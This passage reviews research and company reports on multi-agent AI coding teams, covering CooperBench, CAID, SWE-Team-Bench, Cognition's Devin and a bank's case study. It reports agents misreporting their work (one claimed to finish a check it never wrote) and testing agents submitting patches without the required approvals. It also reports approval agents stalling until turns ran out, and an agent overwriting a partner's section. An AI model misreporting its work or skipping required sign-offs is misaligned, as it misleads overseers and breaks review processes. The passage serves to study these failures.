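Both coders' tests pass, because the mailer's tests replace the unfinished function with a stand-in that returns a dictionary. Git merges the two files without a conflict, since no line changed twice. The program then crashes when it tries to send the first reminder. If the mailer first checks whether `"ana" in find_members(team)`, the program runs without crashing, but Ana never gets her email, because the check is true for the stand-in's dictionary and false for the real function's list of pairs.

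The planner could prevent this by first committing an empty version of the function with its return type written down. It could also schedule the lookup before the mailer, so that the second coder can read the finished code. A test that runs both modules after the merge would catch the error, but only after both coders had finished. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats the whole problem as one of scheduling, in which agents that run at the same time get separate parts of the code, and interface changes go into the main branch before the code that uses them. In the club example the parts were already separate, so only the ordering would have helped.

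### Pairs of coders without a planner

Two benchmarks test what happens when nobody plans how to divide the work. For *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prepared 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents each add one feature in their own copy of the project, and they can message each other at any time. The features are compatible but usually affect overlapping code. A pair succeeds if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

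Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25 percent of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that implemented both features. The paired agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. They were fairly good at agreeing who would edit which lines. Runs with a plan in the first message had a conflict rate of 29.4 percent, compared with 51.5 percent for runs without one. But agents that avoid editing the same lines still need to agree on what the code should do. In one failed run, the agents had agreed on line ranges but never discussed the parameter values that both halves needed.

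Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42 percent, an agent had been told its partner's plan but still worked as if the partner's code would not exist. Broken promises accounted for 32 percent. For example, an agent reported that it had finished a check it never wrote. Communication problems, such as unanswered questions, accounted for the other 26 percent. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes an exchange in which one agent warned that adding the same section to both branches would cause a merge conflict. The other replied that it would add the complete section, including its partner's part.

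In a small test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, some of that drop is unavoidable, because every feature has to work. If features succeed or fail independently, a rate of 68.6 percent for two implies about 57 percent for three and 47 percent for four. The observed rates are lower, so coordination probably got harder as agents were added.

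Later systems have reduced the penalty. *Relic* (2026) reports that its pair of agents solved 79.1 percent of CooperBench tasks, excluding broken ones, compared with 59.1 percent for the best earlier pair without a leader. Newer models may explain part of that rise, so a smaller test that used Claude Opus 4.6 throughout is more informative. On 47 tasks, one agent solved 26, an ordinary pair solved 13 and a Relic pair solved 28. Better coordination therefore removed the loss from working in pairs in this test, but a lead of two tasks is no evidence that a pair outperforms a single agent.

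Mediratta and colleagues used 155 pairs of tasks to separate the causes further. In some pairs, the two pieces of code must share an interface, as in the club example. In others, both tasks change the same code in ways that a simple merge cannot combine, though a single solution to both exists. The table covers 85 of the pairs and shows the percentage solved with Claude Opus 4.8.

| Arrangement | Shared interface | Same code |
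|---|---|---|
| One agent does both tasks | 86 | 62 |
| One agent delegates each task to a subagent | 77 | 58 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 77 | 54 |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 57 | 16 |
| Two agents in parallel, with a shared message file | 63 | 20 |
| The same, and each agent also has the other's task | 83 | 56 |

Agents working in turn recovered most of the loss with about the same number of tokens as agents working in parallel, because the second agent could read the first one's code. Showing the second agent the history of earlier edits did not help, and made it more likely to overwrite them. Transcripts suggest that agents compared those edits with their own task and mistook them for failed attempts at it.

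The last row suggests that missing information causes much of the parallel agents' trouble. When each agent knew the other's task, they came within a few points of the single agent's score. But the agents in that test were also told to solve both tasks together, and they used 2.7 times as many tokens as the single agent on pairs of tasks that change the same code, so each may have done much of both tasks. A planner could instead tell every coder what the coders working alongside it are building, which should take fewer tokens than having each one solve both tasks.

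The failures involving a shared interface closely resemble the club example. In 53 percent of them, the code merged successfully but the two halves had mismatched names, function inputs or data formats.

### CAID against a single agent

In both of those benchmarks, the agents start from two ready-made tasks, whereas CAID's manager starts from a whole project and decides how to divide it. Geng and Neubig tested CAID on two kinds of large task. In Commit0, agents write a whole Python library from its skeleton and tests, and the score is the share of tests passed. In PaperBench, they write the code behind a published research paper, and a language model grades the result. CAID used four engineers on a smaller version of Commit0 with 16 libraries and two engineers on 20 papers from PaperBench. The single agent ran on the same software.

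| Benchmark and model | Single agent (%) | CAID (%) | Cost, compared with single agent | Time, compared with single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 59.1 | 4.3 times | 2.3 times |
| Commit0, MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 | 57.0 | 2.8 times | 2.5 times |
| Commit0, GLM 4.7 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 2.9 times | 1.6 times |
| PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 times | 1.2 times |
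| PaperBench, MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 2.4 times | 1.2 times |
| PaperBench, GLM 4.7 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |

CAID scored higher than the single agent every time, but it also always took longer, even though parallel work was partly meant to save time. The manager has to study the project before coding starts, and merging and testing happen one commit at a time. The single agent also often stopped early, so CAID spent part of the extra time on work the single agent had not done.

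The paper's abstract gives the gains for MiniMax 2.5, which are by far the largest of the three models. On PaperBench, about nine tenths of the gain comes from 13 papers on which the single agent scored zero. These zeros suggest that the single agent often failed to deliver anything gradable, which a better single-agent setup might also fix. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model, the gain is about six points on each benchmark. On PaperBench, the multi-agent system using Sonnet did better than the single agent on 13 papers and worse on 7.

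Doubling the single agent's limit from 100 to 200 steps barely changed its scores, sometimes lowered them, and did not close the gap with CAID. This is evidence against the explanation that CAID does better simply because it has a larger budget, but CAID averaged 313 steps on Commit0 with Claude, compared with 85 for the single agent. Geng and Neubig did not try running the single agent four times and using the library's own tests to choose the best attempt, which would have taken about as many steps as one CAID run.

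In another of their experiments, the engineers shared one folder and relied on instructions to stay out of each other's way. Claude's score fell from 59.1 to 56.1 percent on Commit0 and from 63.3 to 55.5 percent on PaperBench, where it was below the single agent's. Separate copies may have mattered more on PaperBench because a paper, unlike a Commit0 library, does not come with files and import statements that suggest how to divide the work.

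Adding engineers helped only up to a point. On the simpy library, four engineers working on separate files passed 92.1 percent of the tests. With eight, the manager assigned several of them to different functions in the same file, and the pass rate fell to 44.3 percent. The choice of tasks also mattered. On the minitorch library, one CAID run passed 34.3 percent of the tests after an engineer worked on `autodiff.py`, which many other parts of the library depend on. In another run, the manager never assigned that file, and the team passed 8.7 percent, half the single agent's score.

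A good division of work therefore needs pieces that depend little on each other and a planner that can find them. This fits the agent-scaling study, in which teams gained most on tasks with independent parts. *Claim Plane* (2026) cites a similar finding that Co-Coder, which divides the dependency graph mathematically, improved accuracy, cost and time when few dependencies crossed between agents.

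### Agents with different information and permissions

In most of these teams, the roles exist only in the prompts, and any coder could in principle read the whole project. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *TeamBench* that such a team can succeed with one role doing another's work, and the result may not show it. In real organisations, people in different roles also have different information and powers.

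*SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026) turns 246 SWE-bench issues into 250 tasks for teams of four or five agents. Only the implementer can edit the code. A reviewer and a code owner must approve the change, and the code owner's approval must name the files it covers. Only the agent in charge of testing can submit the patch. Some teams also have an agent for quality, security or releases, who must sign off too. Each agent has notes that the others cannot read. The benchmark scores the patch and the process separately.

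| Model | Patch fixes the issue | Team completes the process |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35.2 | 78.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.8 | 47.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.6 | 53.2 |

A completed process was weak evidence of a correct patch. Even with GPT-6.1 Sol, only 36.7 percent of the runs that had every approval and test record fixed the issue. The agents' test command records a test run without executing the project's tests, so the reviewers could only read the code, like the tester in Self-collaboration.

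The low patch scores are also weak evidence about the models' coding ability. The agents worked on shortened copies of the files that each began with a two-line comment that is not in the real project. If a patch included any of that comment, the benchmark could not apply it to the real code. Across 750 runs, 328 patches did not apply, and this problem affected 225 of them. Wang and colleagues' main results include no comparison with a single agent that had all the information, so they do not show how much the division itself reduced performance.

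The agents for quality, security and releases mistakenly lacked access to some of their records. With Claude Opus 5.5, these agents withheld approval in 120 of 150 runs, and in 114 of those the team kept waiting until it ran out of turns. With GPT-6.1 Sol, they withheld approval in 52 runs, and in 49 of those the testing agent submitted the patch anyway. Refusing to approve without evidence is arguably correct, but neither team had a good way to proceed. A human employee would probably have reported the missing records to someone.

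In 40 of the 50 tasks that required changes to several files, the agents' private records named only some of those files, although the opening message listed them all. When teams left a required file unchanged, it was usually one that the records omitted.

### What companies report

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued against such teams in its June 2025 essay "Don't Build Multi-Agents". It wrote that "running multiple agents in collaboration only results in fragile systems", because decisions are too dispersed and agents cannot share enough context (quoted in Floyd, *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*). In the essay's example, two agents build separate parts of a Flappy Bird clone without seeing each other's work, and their choices do not fit together even when both have the full task. In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Cognition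 co-founder Walden Yan compares the loss of information to a game of telephone. MetaGPT's designers made the same comparison in 2023 when they argued for written documents.

Ten months later, Cognition announced that "the landscape is different" and that Devin now used several agents for a few specific purposes. The technology blog gu-log summarises three of them. A reviewer checks code in a fresh conversation, an agent asks a model from another company for advice, and a manager divides a large job among other agents. Cognition kept a modified version of one rule from 2025, under which only one agent writes code at a time while the others contribute advice. CAID lets several agents write at once but merges their work one commit at a time.

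According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production Code Generation and Review at Scale*, Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, and 58 percent of these bugs are severe. The company also uses manager agents for week-long jobs involving several changes, though training models to delegate and communicate well remains difficult.

These reports come from the product's own developer and have no control group. The bug count shows that review finds problems the coding agent missed, but it does not include a false-alarm rate or show how many bugs the coder would have found by rereading its own work. Cognition's change of position is still informative because the company had publicly argued the opposite and sells both kinds of system.

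### One engineer with four role agents

A project at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco divided the work more like a 2023 pipeline, but with a person at the handoffs. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes how one engineer built a digital signature platform in August and September 2025 for people without an account at the bank. The new platform had to work with the bank's older systems. One agent acted as product manager and wrote the user stories, and another read nine code repositories and then turned the stories into detailed specifications. Two more wrote code, one under close supervision for business rules and one on its own for routine work such as connections between services. People did the final checks.

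The engineer delivered five features in three sprints of three weeks. The bank had planned six sprints with four people, at a cost of 492,000 reais. The engineer's time cost 60,000 reais, and the AI tools cost an estimated 5,000 to 7,000. The engineer accepted 90 percent of the generated code at first review without structural changes. All 113 integration tests passed, but the bank's system blocks any feature that fails one, so the delivered features would almost certainly have passed them all. The final checks found one bug, in accessibility.

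Vilas Boas and colleagues report that the effort per "complexity point" fell from 8.93 hours to 2.2, which they call a 51 percent reduction, although it would be 75 percent. The new figure cannot be right either. The project had 890 points, so at 2.2 hours each the work would have taken almost 220 hours a week, and a week has only 168. Another table in the paper gives 2.2 points per hour, or a plausible 45 hours a week. The time saved also depends on the baseline. The same team had previously delivered four or five features in four sprints, so five features would have taken it four or five sprints, not six.

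Even so, one person did in nine weeks what would probably have taken four people at least twelve. This was a single project in a familiar area, with no control group, and the engineer is one of the paper's authors. The engineer had eight years of experience, four of them at the bank. Vilas Boas and colleagues regard that knowledge and the quality of the specifications as the main conditions for success. When a specification left out an undocumented rule of an older system, the agents broke the rule, and the repair took more work than a fuller specification would have. The engineer could recognise such errors and supply the missing rule, which an analyst agent with no access to the bank's unwritten knowledge could not do.

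The time from starting a piece of work to releasing it stayed between 15 and 20 days while output rose, probably because approvals and accessibility checks took as long as before. The arrangement also left the project dependent on one person's memory. For future projects, Vilas Boas and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, a team of two engineers who review each other's direction of the agents and a product specialist who helps mainly at the start.
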